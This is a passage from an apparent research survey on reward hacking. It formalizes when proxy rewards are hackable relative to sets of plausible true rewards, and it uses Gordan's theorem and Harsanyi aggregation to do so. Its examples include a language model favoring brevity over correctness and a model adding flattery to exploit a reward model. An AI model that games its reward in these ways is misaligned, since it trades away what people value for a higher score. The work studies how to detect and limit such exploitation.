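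If the set contains candidates for a single unknown true reward, a proxy that is hackable for every member is certainly hackable, but we may not know which switch is harmful. If the proxy is unanimously hackable, we can name a harmful switch without knowing the true reward. If the set instead contains the true rewards of different people, hackability for every member means that each person can object to some switch, while unanimous hackability means that they can all object to the same one.

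Switching policies cannot both raise and lower the same return, so a reward never forms a hackable pair with itself. A proxy that belongs to U is therefore never hackable for every member, and never unanimously hackable, however bad it is for the other members. The same is true if U contains a reward equivalent to the proxy, or a trivial reward. Proxies often belong to U. For example, if U is the feasible set for some feedback, and developers choose the proxy from the rewards that fit that feedback, the proxy is in U.

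Adding a reward to U can make a proxy hackable for some member, but it can't make a proxy hackable for every member, or unanimously hackable, if it wasn't already. Greater uncertainty about the true reward therefore makes unanimous hacks rarer, although it doesn't improve the proxy.

#### Correct answers and short answers

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a proxy that is harmful under some candidate true rewards and harmless under others. Developers often train a language model on a sum of rewards, for example 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for a short one. In the paper's simplified model of this training, the language model can aim for brevity, aim for correctness, or do something that earns neither reward. In one simulation, aiming for brevity always gives a short answer and gives a correct one 10% of the time. Aiming for correctness gives a correct answer 91%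 of the time and a short one 10% of the time.

| | Aim for brevity | Aim for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: correctness + brevity | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| True: correctness only | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| True: 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| True: 0.52 correctness + 0.48 brevity | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Switching from correctness to brevity raises the proxy return. The switch is a hack if the true reward is correctness alone or the 0.9–0.1 mixture, but not if it is the 0.52–0.48 mixture. Li and colleagues derive that, with these values, the switch is a hack whenever the true reward gives correctness more than about 1.11 times the weight of brevity. The effect also appeared in real training. Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems within four attempts when trained with a brevity reward added to correctness, compared with 58% when the developers counted brevity only for correct answers.

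Their definition of hacking is narrower than the ordinary definition of a hackable pair, because it requires the switch to end at a policy that is optimal for the proxy. Under the ordinary definition, the sum is hackable even with respect to the 0.52–0.48 mixture, because the two rewards are not equivalent and the language model can randomize.

### Two disagreeing members are enough

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that when the policy set Π contains an open set, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. To extend this to a plausible set U, suppose that U contains two rewards R₁ and R₂ that are non-trivial and not equivalent on Π, and that some non-trivial proxy P is unhackable with respect to every reward in U.

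1. P and R₁ are non-trivial and unhackable, so by Theorem 1 they are equivalent.
2. P and R₂ are equivalent for the same reason.
3. Two rewards that each order the policies in the same way as P also order them in the same way as each other. R₁ and R₂ are therefore equivalent, which contradicts the assumption.

So every non-trivial proxy is hackable for some member. The argument depends on Theorem 1 because unhackability is not transitive, and the theorem turns it into equivalence, which is transitive. The size of the disagreement between R₁ and R₂ does not matter. If two raters' rewards differ only in the third decimal place, but the difference changes the order of even one pair of policies, no non-trivial proxy is unhackable for both.

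Theorem 1 also implies that, on a policy set that contains an open set, a proxy is hackable for every member of U exactly when the proxy is non-trivial and no member is trivial or equivalent to it. If the members are non-trivial, almost any proxy written by hand or fitted to noisy data meets this condition. Neither definition therefore separates good proxies from bad ones very well when policies can randomize freely. Unanimous hackability does separate them, and a small example shows how.

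### Two people and three rooms

Suppose two people share the house the robot cleans. Their rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), so one cares most about the attic and the other about the kitchen. The table gives the returns of the robot's eight deterministic policies under both rewards and under two possible proxies.

| Rooms cleaned | True (3, 1, 1) | True (1, 1, 3) | Proxy (1, 0, 1) | Proxy (4, 2, 4) |
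|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| kitchen | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| attic, bedroom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| attic, kitchen | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The two people strictly disagree about four of the 28 pairs of policies. In each of these pairs, one policy cleans the attic but not the kitchen, and the other cleans the kitchen but not the attic. The proxy (1, 0, 1) gives all of these policies a return of 1, so they tie. On the other 24 pairs, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to either person. It is therefore unhackable for all members over the eight deterministic policies, even though it gives no reward for cleaning the bedroom, which both people want clean.

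The proxy (4, 2, 4), the sum of the two true rewards, does worse by this standard. It ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, 6 to 4, while the person with the reward (1, 1, 3) ranks them below it, 2 to 3. It also ranks the bedroom and kitchen together above the attic, while the other person ranks them below it. The proxy is therefore hackable for every member. But it is not unanimously hackable, because any switch that lowers both people's returns also lowers their sum.

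This example also shows a weakness of hackability for every member. Suppose we add the average of the two rewards, (2, 1, 2), to the plausible set. It is equivalent to (4, 2, 4), so the proxy is no longer hackable for every member, although neither person has changed their mind. In contrast, adding averages to U never changes whether a proxy is hackable for some member or unanimously hackable. If a switch lowers the return under an average of rewards, it lowers the return under at least one of them. If it lowers the return under all of them, it also lowers the return under their average.

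### Disputed pairs in a finite set of policies

The proxy (1, 0, 1) is safe for both people because it gives equal returns to the two policies in every pair they dispute. Any proxy that is unhackable for all members must do the same. If one member ranks π strictly above π′ and another ranks it strictly below, a proxy that ranks either policy above the other reverses one member's ranking. For a pair that the members do not dispute, the proxy only has to avoid strictly reversing any member's ranking. A proxy is unhackable for all members if and only if it meets both conditions.

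Each forced tie is a linear equation on the proxy, P · (F(π) − F(π′)) = 0. Let the proxy in the room example be (a, b, k). The two people disagree about whether cleaning the attic is better than cleaning the kitchen, so a = k. They also disagree about whether cleaning the attic is better than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, so a = b + k. Together these give b = 0, and the proxy is (a, 0, a). Both people prefer a clean attic and kitchen to no clean rooms, so a must be positive unless the proxy is trivial. Up to scaling, (1, 0, 1) is therefore the only non-trivial proxy that is unhackable for both people.

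If a third person with the reward (1, 3, 1) moves in, no such proxy remains. This person ranks the bedroom above the attic, while the person with the reward (3, 1, 1) ranks the attic above the bedroom, so a must equal b, and all three values are then zero.

Skalse and colleagues count dimensions in this way to decide when a single reward has a simplification, which is a proxy that keeps all the reward's ties and adds at least one more. The same counting applies to disputes, where each tie that does not follow from earlier ones removes one dimension from the space of possible proxies. Once the differences F(π) − F(π′) of the disputed pairs span all the differences between occupancy measures in Π, only trivial proxies remain. So a set of two or three rewards may have no non-trivial unhackable proxy, even though a single reward always has one on a finite policy set unless all the occupancy measures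 lie on a line.

It does not take much disagreement to reach this point. Suppose a language model can give four responses to a prompt, and two raters rank them as follows, best first:

- one rater: A, B, C, D
- the other rater: B, D, A, C

They agree on three of the six pairs but dispute A against B, A against D, and C against D. A proxy that is unhackable for both has to tie each disputed pair, so it gives all four responses the same reward, even though both raters rank B above C. In general, if we draw a line between every two responses whose order some raters dispute, the proxy has to give joined responses the same reward. If the lines connect all the responses, the proxy is trivial.

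The guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* covers a set of two policies, the optimized policy and the reference policy. With one pair of policies, only one switch raises the proxy return, so a proxy that is hackable for every plausible reward is also unanimously hackable. If the plausible rewards differ on whether optimization improved on the reference policy, every proxy that ranks one of the two policies above the other is hackable for some plausible reward, so no repair of the proxy can make the guarantee hold for all of them.

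### Randomization and unanimous hacks

The proxy (1, 0, 1), which is unhackable for both people over the deterministic policies, becomes unanimously hackable once the robot can randomize. Suppose the robot switches from always cleaning only the bedroom to cleaning the attic with probability 0.1, the kitchen with probability 0.1, and never the bedroom. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.2, while both people's returns fall from 1 to 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4.

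The proxy (4, 2, 4) does not have this problem, because a switch cannot lower both people's returns and raise their sum, even when policies are randomized. The next table compares these two proxies with (3, 1, 1), which is one person's reward.

| Proxy | Over the eight deterministic policies | Over all randomized policies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | unhackable for all members | unanimously hackable |
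| (4, 2, 4) | hackable for every member, but not unanimously | hackable for every member, but not unanimously |
| (3, 1, 1) | hackable for some member, but not for every member | hackable for some member, but not for every member |

A proxy can look best under one definition and policy set and worst under another. When U is finite and Π contains an open set, the proxies with no unanimous hacks are, apart from one degenerate case, the weighted sums of the plausible rewards with no negative weights.

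#### The derivation

The proof uses Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of linear inequalities. For any finite list of vectors, either some vector d has a positive inner product with every vector in the list, or some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the list equal to zero, but not both. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for the related Farkas lemma that also helps here: when a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is an impossible inequality, such as 0 > 0.

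Let U consist of R₁, …, Rₙ.

1. A switch from π to π′ changes the occupancy measure by d = F(π′) − F(π), and changes the return under any reward R by R · d. The switch is a unanimous hack if P · d > 0 and −Rᵢ · d > 0 for every i.
2. Multiplying d by a positive number does not affect these signs. As in the geometric proof of Theorem 1, some policy in Π leaves room to move a little in every available direction. So a unanimous hack exists if and only if some available direction d satisfies all the inequalities.
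3. Apply Gordan's theorem to P, −R₁, …, −Rₙ, with d limited to the available directions. No suitable d exists if and only if there are numbers κ, λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and not all zero, for which κP − λ₁R₁ − … − λₙRₙ has a zero inner product with every available direction.
4. A reward with a zero inner product with every available direction gives all policies the same return, so it is trivial. The condition is therefore κP = λ₁R₁ + … + λₙRₙ + (a trivial reward).

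If κ is positive, dividing by it shows that P is a non-negative weighted sum of the plausible rewards, up to a trivial reward. If κ is zero, some weighted sum of the plausible rewards, with weights not all zero, is trivial. No switch can then lower the return under every plausible reward, because that would lower the return under the weighted sum, which cannot change.

With only one plausible reward R, the condition becomes κP = λR plus a trivial reward. If κ and λ are both positive, P and R are equivalent, and if either is zero, P or R is trivial. Theorem 1 is therefore the one-reward case of this result.

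A non-negative weighted sum of the plausible rewards is not unanimously hackable on any policy set, including finite ones. The converse, that every other proxy is unanimously hackable, requires the policy set to have volume. For example, the proxy (1, 0, 1) is not a non-negative weighted sum of (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), because it gives the bedroom zero value, while any such sum with a positive weight gives it a positive value. Yet this proxy is not unanimously hackable over the eight deterministic policies.

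The result also applies when the proxy is the sum of correctness and brevity. All three candidate true rewards in that example give correctness more weight than brevity, so no non-negative combination of them can weight the two equally, as the sum does. There must therefore be a switch that is a hack against all three, including the 0.52–0.48 mixture. One such switch goes from always aiming for correctness to aiming for brevity 95% of the time and getting no reward the other 5%. The proxy return rises from 1.01 to 1.045, while the return under the 0.52–0.48 mixture falls from 0.521 to 0.505. The returns under the other two candidates fall far more.

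#### A published version

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove nearly the same statement for functions f₀, f₁, …, fₙ whose vectors of values (f₀(x), …, fₙ(x)) form a convex set. They assume that f₀ rises whenever all the others rise, and conclude that κf₀ = λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ + μ, where μ is a constant, κ and the λᵢ are non-negative, and at least one λᵢ is positive. Policy returns meet the convexity condition when Π contains all policies, because the occupancy measures then form a convex polytope and return is linear on it. So f₀ can be the proxy return and the other functions can be the returns under the plausible rewards.

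De Meyer and Mongin assume slightly more, requiring the proxy to rise whenever every member's return rises, whereas a proxy that is never unanimously hackable may stay level. A trivial proxy is therefore never unanimously hackable but violates their condition. Their proof separates two convex sets with a plane, which is another way to reach the kind of conclusion Gordan's theorem gives.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

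Economists used the same mathematics to study how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) assumes that society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

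Harsanyi's setting translates exactly to a language model that answers a single prompt. A policy is a lottery over responses, the plausible rewards are the individuals' utilities, and the proxy is society's utility. Harsanyi had to assume that society's preferences follow expected utility, but this assumption holds automatically for a proxy reward because training compares policies by their expected return.

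Stronger agreement conditions limit the weights. The table's first three rows translate Pivato's summary of the theorem, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, and the last row is the result from Gordan's theorem.

| What the proxy must do | Its weights on the plausible rewards |
|---|---|
| Tie any two policies that every member ties | may have any sign |
| Rank π at least as high as π′ whenever every member does | none negative |
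| Also rank π strictly higher if at least one of those members does | can all be positive |
| Never be unanimously hackable | none negative, unless some weighted sum of the members is trivial |

John Weymark's *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993) covers the case where society only has to follow strict unanimous preferences, which is the condition in economics closest to the absence of unanimous hacks. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) proves that, for two parties, respecting their agreement, including when only one of them has a strict preference, means putting positive weight on both utilities. The proof finds a direction that lowers the joint utility but neither party's own utility, then takes a small step in that direction from an interior lottery. Step 2 of the derivation above does the same with policies.

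The tie condition in the table's first row has a practical consequence. Suppose a reward model gives extra reward for flattery, and no plausible reward gives flattery any value. Then no weighted sum of the plausible rewards can reproduce the extra reward. If some switch lowers the return under every plausible reward, the reward model is unanimously hackable, because the language model can add enough flattery to make up for a small loss in everything people value.

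#### What the weights mean

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that Harsanyi's theorem shows that social welfare is a weighted sum but doesn't identify the weights. For the two people in the house, (4, 2, 4) has weights 1 and 1, while (7, 3, 5) has weights 2 and 1. Both are safe from unanimous hacks, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

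Once someone has chosen a proxy, we can often recover its weights. According to Pivato's summary, the weights are unique up to a common factor if each individual has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. The two people meet this condition because only the person with the reward (3, 1, 1) cares whether the robot cleans the attic or the bedroom, and only the other cares whether it cleans the kitchen or the bedroom.

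But the weights still depend on how we scale each person's reward. If we write (3, 1, 1) as (6, 2, 2), no policy comparison changes, yet that person's weight in (4, 2, 4) drops from 1 to 0.5. A weight therefore doesn't measure how much a proxy favors someone until we have fixed a common scale. Peitler and Schlag add further axioms, including equal treatment of individuals, that lead to a rule that scales each person's worst alternative to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up the results. Both people's returns run from 0 to 5, so this rule gives one fifth of (4, 2, 4), which is equivalent to that proxy. Their axioms don't specify whether "best" and "worst" refer to the alternatives now available or to all conceivable ones, and this choice can change the weights.

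The economist Amartya Sen objected to reading Harsanyi's theorem as a case for utilitarianism. As Mongin (1994) reports, Sen wanted an axiomatization in which individual utilities have an independent formulation and the weights satisfy an invariance requirement. The derivation for proxies is open to a similar objection, because it shows only that suitable weights exist for one given proxy and one given plausible set. If the raters changed their minds and developers fitted a new proxy, it could also escape unanimous hacks, but with completely different weights.

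### How much protection unanimity gives

A proxy can be safe from unanimous hacks and still serve only one person. The proxy (3, 1, 1) is a weighted sum with weights 1 and 0. If the robot has time for only one room, this proxy makes it clean the attic every day. The other person gets a return of 1 when 3 was possible, but this is not a unanimous hack because the person who cares about the attic gets what they want.

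The degenerate case gives even less protection. De Meyer and Mongin illustrate it with two individuals whose utilities are exact opposites. In the house, one person might want the bedroom cleaned, with the reward (0, 1, 0), while the other is sleeping there and wants to be left alone, with the reward (0, −1, 0). No switch between policies lowers both returns, so every proxy is safe from unanimous hacks, even one that rewards the robot for wrecking the attic. De Meyer and Mongin rule this out by requiring at least one pair of alternatives that all individuals rank strictly in the same order. If a plausible set includes both "citations are good" and "citations are bad", it is worth checking whether such a pair exists before treating the lack of unanimous hacks as reassuring.

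#### Small errors in the proxy

The weighted sums of two rewards form a flat wedge in the three-dimensional space of room rewards, so a tiny error can push a proxy out of it. Suppose a developer aims for (4, 2, 4) but ends up with (4, 2.1, 4). The robot can switch from cleaning the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.26 each to always cleaning the bedroom. This raises the proxy return from 2.08 to 2.1 but lowers both people's returns from 1.04 to 1. A language model has vastly more possible responses than there are rewards in any short list of plausible ones, so a fitted reward model will almost always lie outside the corresponding wedge. Strictly speaking, it will be unanimously hackable, unless the plausible rewards are so opposed that the degenerate case applies.

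The harm is limited if the error is small. The proxy (4, 2.1, 4) is the sum of the two people's rewards plus 0.1 for the bedroom. Switching policies can gain at most 0.1 from this extra term, so the proxy return can rise only if the two people together lose less than 0.1. In the example they lose 0.08. In general, the weighted total of the members' losses in a unanimous hack is smaller than the most that switching policies can gain from the error. This bound is reassuring only if the error is small everywhere, but a reward model's error may be large on responses that no rater has compared.

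We could therefore ignore disagreements below some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for faulty models of the environment, counting a mismatch only if the two policies' values differ by more than ε under each model. If we require every person to lose more than 0.05, then (4, 2.1, 4) is not unanimously hackable, since at least one person always loses less than that. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds the same kind of tolerance to Harsanyi's theorem, connecting agreement conditions that hold up to ε with weighted sums that are accurate up to ε.

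#### Infinite plausible sets

Gordan's theorem covers only finite lists of rewards, and most feasible sets are infinite, but often checking a finite list is enough. Suppose the plausible rewards are (1, 1.5, k) for every kitchen value k from 2 to 3. Return is linear in the reward, so a switch that lowers the return at both k = 2 and k = 3 also lowers it for every value in between. We can test for unanimous hacks using just the two end points. The same works for any set made up of all weighted averages of finitely many rewards.

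Without end points, the result needs a correction. Suppose that only the attic and bedroom matter, and the plausible rewards are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on. The proxy (1, 0) is not unanimously hackable, because any switch that cleans the attic more often raises the return under the plausible rewards that give the attic a high enough value. But (1, 0) is not a non-negative weighted sum of these rewards, because they all give the bedroom a positive value. It is only a limit of such sums, because dividing (n, 1) by n gives (1, 1/n), which approaches (1, 0) as n grows.

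## Averages and probabilities over plausible true rewards

The proxies that avoid unanimous hacks are weighted sums of the plausible rewards, but the derivation does not determine the weights. A probability distribution over the plausible rewards provides them. Each reward's weight is the probability that it is the true one if exactly one is true, or how much the person who holds it counts if several people have different rewards.

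Given a distribution over plausible true rewards, "expected hackability" can mean at least three things, and a proxy that does perfectly on one may do very badly on another. We can check whether some switch between policies raises the proxy return while lowering the expected true return. We can calculate the probability that the true reward forms a hackable pair with the proxy. Or we can estimate the share of policy comparisons that the proxy gets wrong.

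### Expected true return

Let R be the unknown true reward and R̄ its mean under the distribution. Because return is linear in the reward,

E[J_R(π)] = E[R · F(π)] = E[R] · F(π) = J_R̄(π).

This is why lava counted as neutral in the earlier example, where rewards of −10 and +10 were equally likely. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the equivalence by adapting a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

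Hackability in expectation also depends only on the mean of the distribution, R̄. A switch of policy lowers the expected true return exactly when it lowers the return under R̄, so a proxy P is hackable in expectation if and only if P and R̄ form a hackable pair. By Theorem 1, if the policy set contains an open set and R̄ is non-trivial, the only non-trivial proxies that are unhackable in expectation are those equivalent to R̄. If the two people with rewards (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are weighted equally, R̄ is (2, 1, 2).

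More proxies are unhackable in expectation when only the eight deterministic policies are considered. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is also unhackable in this sense because it never reverses the order that (2, 1, 2) gives these policies.

A proxy that is unhackable in expectation can still do badly under the true reward. For example, switching from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom lowers the true return by 1 if the true reward is (1, 1, 3), but it raises the expected return because the return under the other candidate rises by 3. Objectives that penalize risk give such losses more weight and don't reduce to the mean.

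*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity for Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the distribution. The best achievable return under each candidate doesn't depend on the policy we choose, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the lowest Bayesian regret. That regret may still be large. If the robot has time for one room, cleaning the attic or the kitchen has an expected return of 2, whereas a robot that knew the true reward would always get 3. Finding out which reward is true before choosing a room would therefore raise the expected return by 1.

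The mean is the best target only if we have to commit to one reward now. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that when a language model's eventual objectives are uncertain, training it towards one fixed weighting makes it less adaptable to other weightings.

### The missing common scale

Multiplying (3, 1, 1) by ten leaves that person's ranking of policies unchanged but changes the mean of the two rewards from (2, 1, 2) to (15.5, 5.5, 6.5). The new mean ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, 15.5 to 12, while the original mean ranks it below them, 2 to 3. The two means therefore form a hackable pair, although each is unhackable in expectation under the scaling used to compute it.

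The new scale has the same effect as changing the probabilities. If we keep the original rewards and give (3, 1, 1) a probability of 10/11, the mean is again proportional to (31, 11, 13). Adding a constant to one candidate has no such effect, because it adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy.

Noiseless comparisons don't determine a reward's scale, and Bradley-Terry comparisons determine it only because the model assumes a fixed amount of noise. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover a population's average reward and assume that the noise in every user's choices has the same spread. Under this assumption, a user who answers more consistently has a reward with a larger scale, which gives that user more influence on the average. The user may be more consistent because they care more, or just because they read the responses more carefully.

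Another approach is to fix the value of one thing for everybody. If we set the value of cleaning the attic to 1 for both people, their rewards become (1, 1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1, 3), and the sum is proportional to (6, 4, 10). Fixing the kitchen's value instead gives (10, 4, 6). The robot's preference between the attic and the kitchen therefore depends on which room's value we fix.

#### Range, variance and norm

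Normalization sets the scale using the rewards themselves. The AI Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines range normalization, which gives every reward the same minimum and maximum, as Peitler and Schlag's rule does. It also defines a variant that fixes the maximum and the mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalizing the variance instead, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives each person or theory an equal say. Another option is to treat each reward as a vector and give them all the same norm, or length.

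All three undo the multiplication by ten in the room example, but they don't always agree. Suppose one person has the reward (3, 3, 1) and the other cares only about the kitchen, with reward (0, 0, 7). Both people's returns run from 0 to 7, so range normalization leaves the rewards unchanged. The variances over the eight deterministic policies, each counted equally, are 4.75 and 12.25. To equalize them, we have to multiply the first reward by about 1.6.

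| Normalization | Sum of the two rewards | Attic and bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | (3, 3, 8) | 6 | 8 |
| variance or norm | (4.8, 4.8, 8.6) | 9.6 | 8.6 |

Range normalization assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone. One extreme value can therefore make the other differences in a person's reward count for very little. If someone gives one terrible response −100 and all others between 0 and 1, normalization shrinks the differences among the others about a hundredfold.

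Variance normalization assumes that typical differences matter equally, so we have to decide what is typical. Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so if we count them all equally, the variance mostly measures how people rate gibberish. Weighting responses by their probability under the reference policy seems more sensible, but then changing the reference policy changes how much each person counts.

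Adding a constant to the reward of every response changes the norm but not how the reward ranks policies. For three responses to one prompt, (1, 0, 0) and (11, 10, 10) rank all policies identically, but their norms are 1 and about 18. We therefore have to remove the constant first, here by subtracting the average reward of the responses. Equalizing norms is then the same as equalizing variances, with every response weighted equally.

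Normalization also erases real differences in stakes. If driving through lava might destroy the robot or only scratch its paint, and the two candidate rewards differ in scale for that reason, giving them the same scale makes the scratch count as much as the destruction.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* puts candidate true rewards on a common scale by assuming that each assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1. It judges a policy by its expected true return. Performance is catastrophic if the policy that maximizes the proxy has an expected true return below a threshold, which is at most the return achievable by a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The limits of −1 and 1 bound each candidate's influence but don't equalize it. A candidate whose values run from −0.1 to 0.1 has a tenth of the influence of one that uses the full range.

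### The probability of a hackable pair

We can avoid the problem of scale by using only each candidate's ranking of policies. For a given proxy, we then add up the probabilities of the candidates that form a hackable pair with it.

When policies can randomize freely, this probability is almost always one. By Theorem 1, a reward R is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial proxy P only if R = cP + (a trivial reward) for some c ≥ 0. In the room example, the only trivial reward is (0, 0, 0), so the rewards that are unhackable with respect to P form a single ray from the origin in three-dimensional space. That ray has probability zero under any distribution with a probability density.

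The argument works in any environment where the occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. A single prompt with three possible responses meets this condition.

This makes precise the remark by Skalse and colleagues that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". It also makes the probability useless for comparing proxies. Suppose the distribution is a very narrow bell curve around (2, 1, 2). The proxies (2, 1, 2) and (−2, −1, −2) are then both hackable with probability one, even though the second rewards the robot for leaving everything dirty.

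If there are finitely many candidates, a proxy's probability of being hackable can be lower, but minimizing it favors copying one of the candidates. With equal weights on (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), the proxy (3, 1, 1) has a probability of 0.5, while the mean has a probability of 1. With a hundred equally likely candidates (1, 1.5, k), where k = 2.00, 2.01, ..., 2.99, copying any one of them gives a probability of 0.99. That is only slightly lower than the probability of 1 for a proxy that punishes all cleaning, even though the candidates hardly differ.

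The probability of hackability can be more informative over a finite policy set. If k is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3, the proxy (1, 1, 1) is hackable over the eight deterministic policies only when k is above 2.5, so the probability is 0.5.

### The share of misordered comparisons

A proxy reward P and a true reward R are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, so it is natural to count these reversals. Let d be the change in occupancy measure when the robot switches from one policy to another. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders when P · d and R · d have opposite signs.

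Suppose every available direction of d is equally likely. Only the part of d that lies in the plane containing P and R affects the two signs, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere around a full circle. P · d is positive on one half of the circle, and R · d is positive on another half, rotated by the angle θ between the two rewards. The signs differ on two wedges of θ degrees each. The share of misordered comparisons is therefore

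2θ/360 = θ/180.

Here θ is the projected angle, measured after removing the trivial parts of both rewards. The mean (2, 1, 2) is 25.2° from each person's reward, so it misorders 14% of comparisons for each of them. The next table compares several proxies under all three standards. It assigns equal probabilities to (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) and allows randomized policies.

| Proxy | In expected true return | Probability of a hackable pair | Average share misordered |
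|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | unhackable | 1 | 14% |
| (3, 1, 1) | hackable | 0.5 | 14% |
| (31, 11, 13) | hackable | 1 | 14% |
| (1, 0, 1) | hackable | 1 | 17% |

The first three proxies tie in the last column because they all lie between the two people's rewards. Moving a proxy towards one person's reward reduces its angle to that reward and increases its angle to the other by the same amount. The proxy (3, 1, 1), for example, misorders no comparisons for one person and 28% for the other. The average share doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but it doesn't determine how to divide the errors between people.

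#### Real comparisons are not random directions

The result depends on which comparisons we choose. Among the 28 pairs of deterministic policies, (2, 1, 2) reverses the order given by (1, 1, 3) only once, for the attic and bedroom versus the kitchen alone. The reversal rate is then less than 4% instead of 14%.

Aouad and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger example. They used a language model to simulate 200 people from their survey answers, estimated how often each would prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs, and represented each person's reward as a vector with 2,880 entries. A reward fitted by the standard method was at an angle of about 63° to the population's mean reward. If differences between responses were equally likely to point in any direction, the fitted reward would misorder 35% of pairs, but it disagreed with the mean on only 12–13%. Their own method reduced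 the angle to 41°, which would imply 23% disagreement under the same assumption, but the observed disagreement was under 8%. The gap probably arises because real responses differ mostly along directions where the two rewards agree.

Training does not choose directions at random either. In the plane of P and R, the misordered directions that raise the proxy return are between 90° − θ and 90° away from P, so they raise it slowly. A step along P also raises the true return whenever θ is below 90°. But the robot can't clean a room with a probability above 1, and once it reaches such a limit, the misordered directions may be the only ones that still raise the proxy return.

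### Counting the comparisons that training makes

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a version of the probabilistic relaxation that Skalse and colleagues suggested, considering only the policies that training passes through. In their setting, an automatic verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. It accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a response with probability p, and a share q of accepted responses are wrong, the proxy return is p and the true return is p(1 − q).

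They prove that training passes from one policy to a later one with a higher proxy return and a lower true return if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses replace right ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. For example, if p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the true return falls from 0.45 to 0.42. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient along a smooth path. Wrong responses that the verifier accepts then contribute to each step in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so hacking can reinforce itself.

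To apply this condition, we need to know q. Many ways of labeling the accepted responses as right or wrong are consistent with the verifier, and together they form a plausible set. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record has the same distribution under all of them, so we can't infer the probability of a hack from the record alone. We need prior assumptions or extra information, such as their audits of some accepted responses.

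Other researchers have changed how they count misordered comparisons. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient, a common training method, generally doesn't make a response more likely if its proxy reward is below the current average. Misranking two responses that both score below average therefore usually does little harm. Some errors help. If a mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and a proxy that underrates that response can avoid this.

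Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust ranking accuracy, the usual measure of how often a reward model picks the better response. Their version ignores errors where all the worse responses score below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely responses did not consistently help.

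Given a distribution over true rewards, the two-policy comparison in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* yields the probability that optimization lowers the true reward, which is more useful than the probability that a hackable pair exists. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, k), the reference policy cleans the kitchen, and the optimized policy cleans the attic and bedroom. The probability that optimization lowers the true reward is 0.5 if k is uniformly distributed between 2 and 3, and 0 if k is always between 2 and 2.4.

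### Ignoring small reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggested an approximate version that counts a reversal only if the true return falls by more than some ε. This avoids the all-or-nothing result of Theorem 1, under which even a difference in the third decimal place matters. Suppose two raters have the rewards (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 1.5, 2.001), and we use the first as the proxy. Then no switch that raises the proxy return can lower the second rater's return by more than 0.001.

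More generally, suppose the proxy return of every policy is within ε of its true return. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can then lower the true return by less than 2ε, since the proxy return is at most ε too high for the new policy and at most ε too low for the old one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this bound to a method that accepts or rejects pieces of training experience. If the method's estimates of return are accurate to within ε, accepting a piece lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, and the method never rejects a piece that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. The actual loss may be smaller, because the method evaluates both options with the same estimator and some of the errors cancel.

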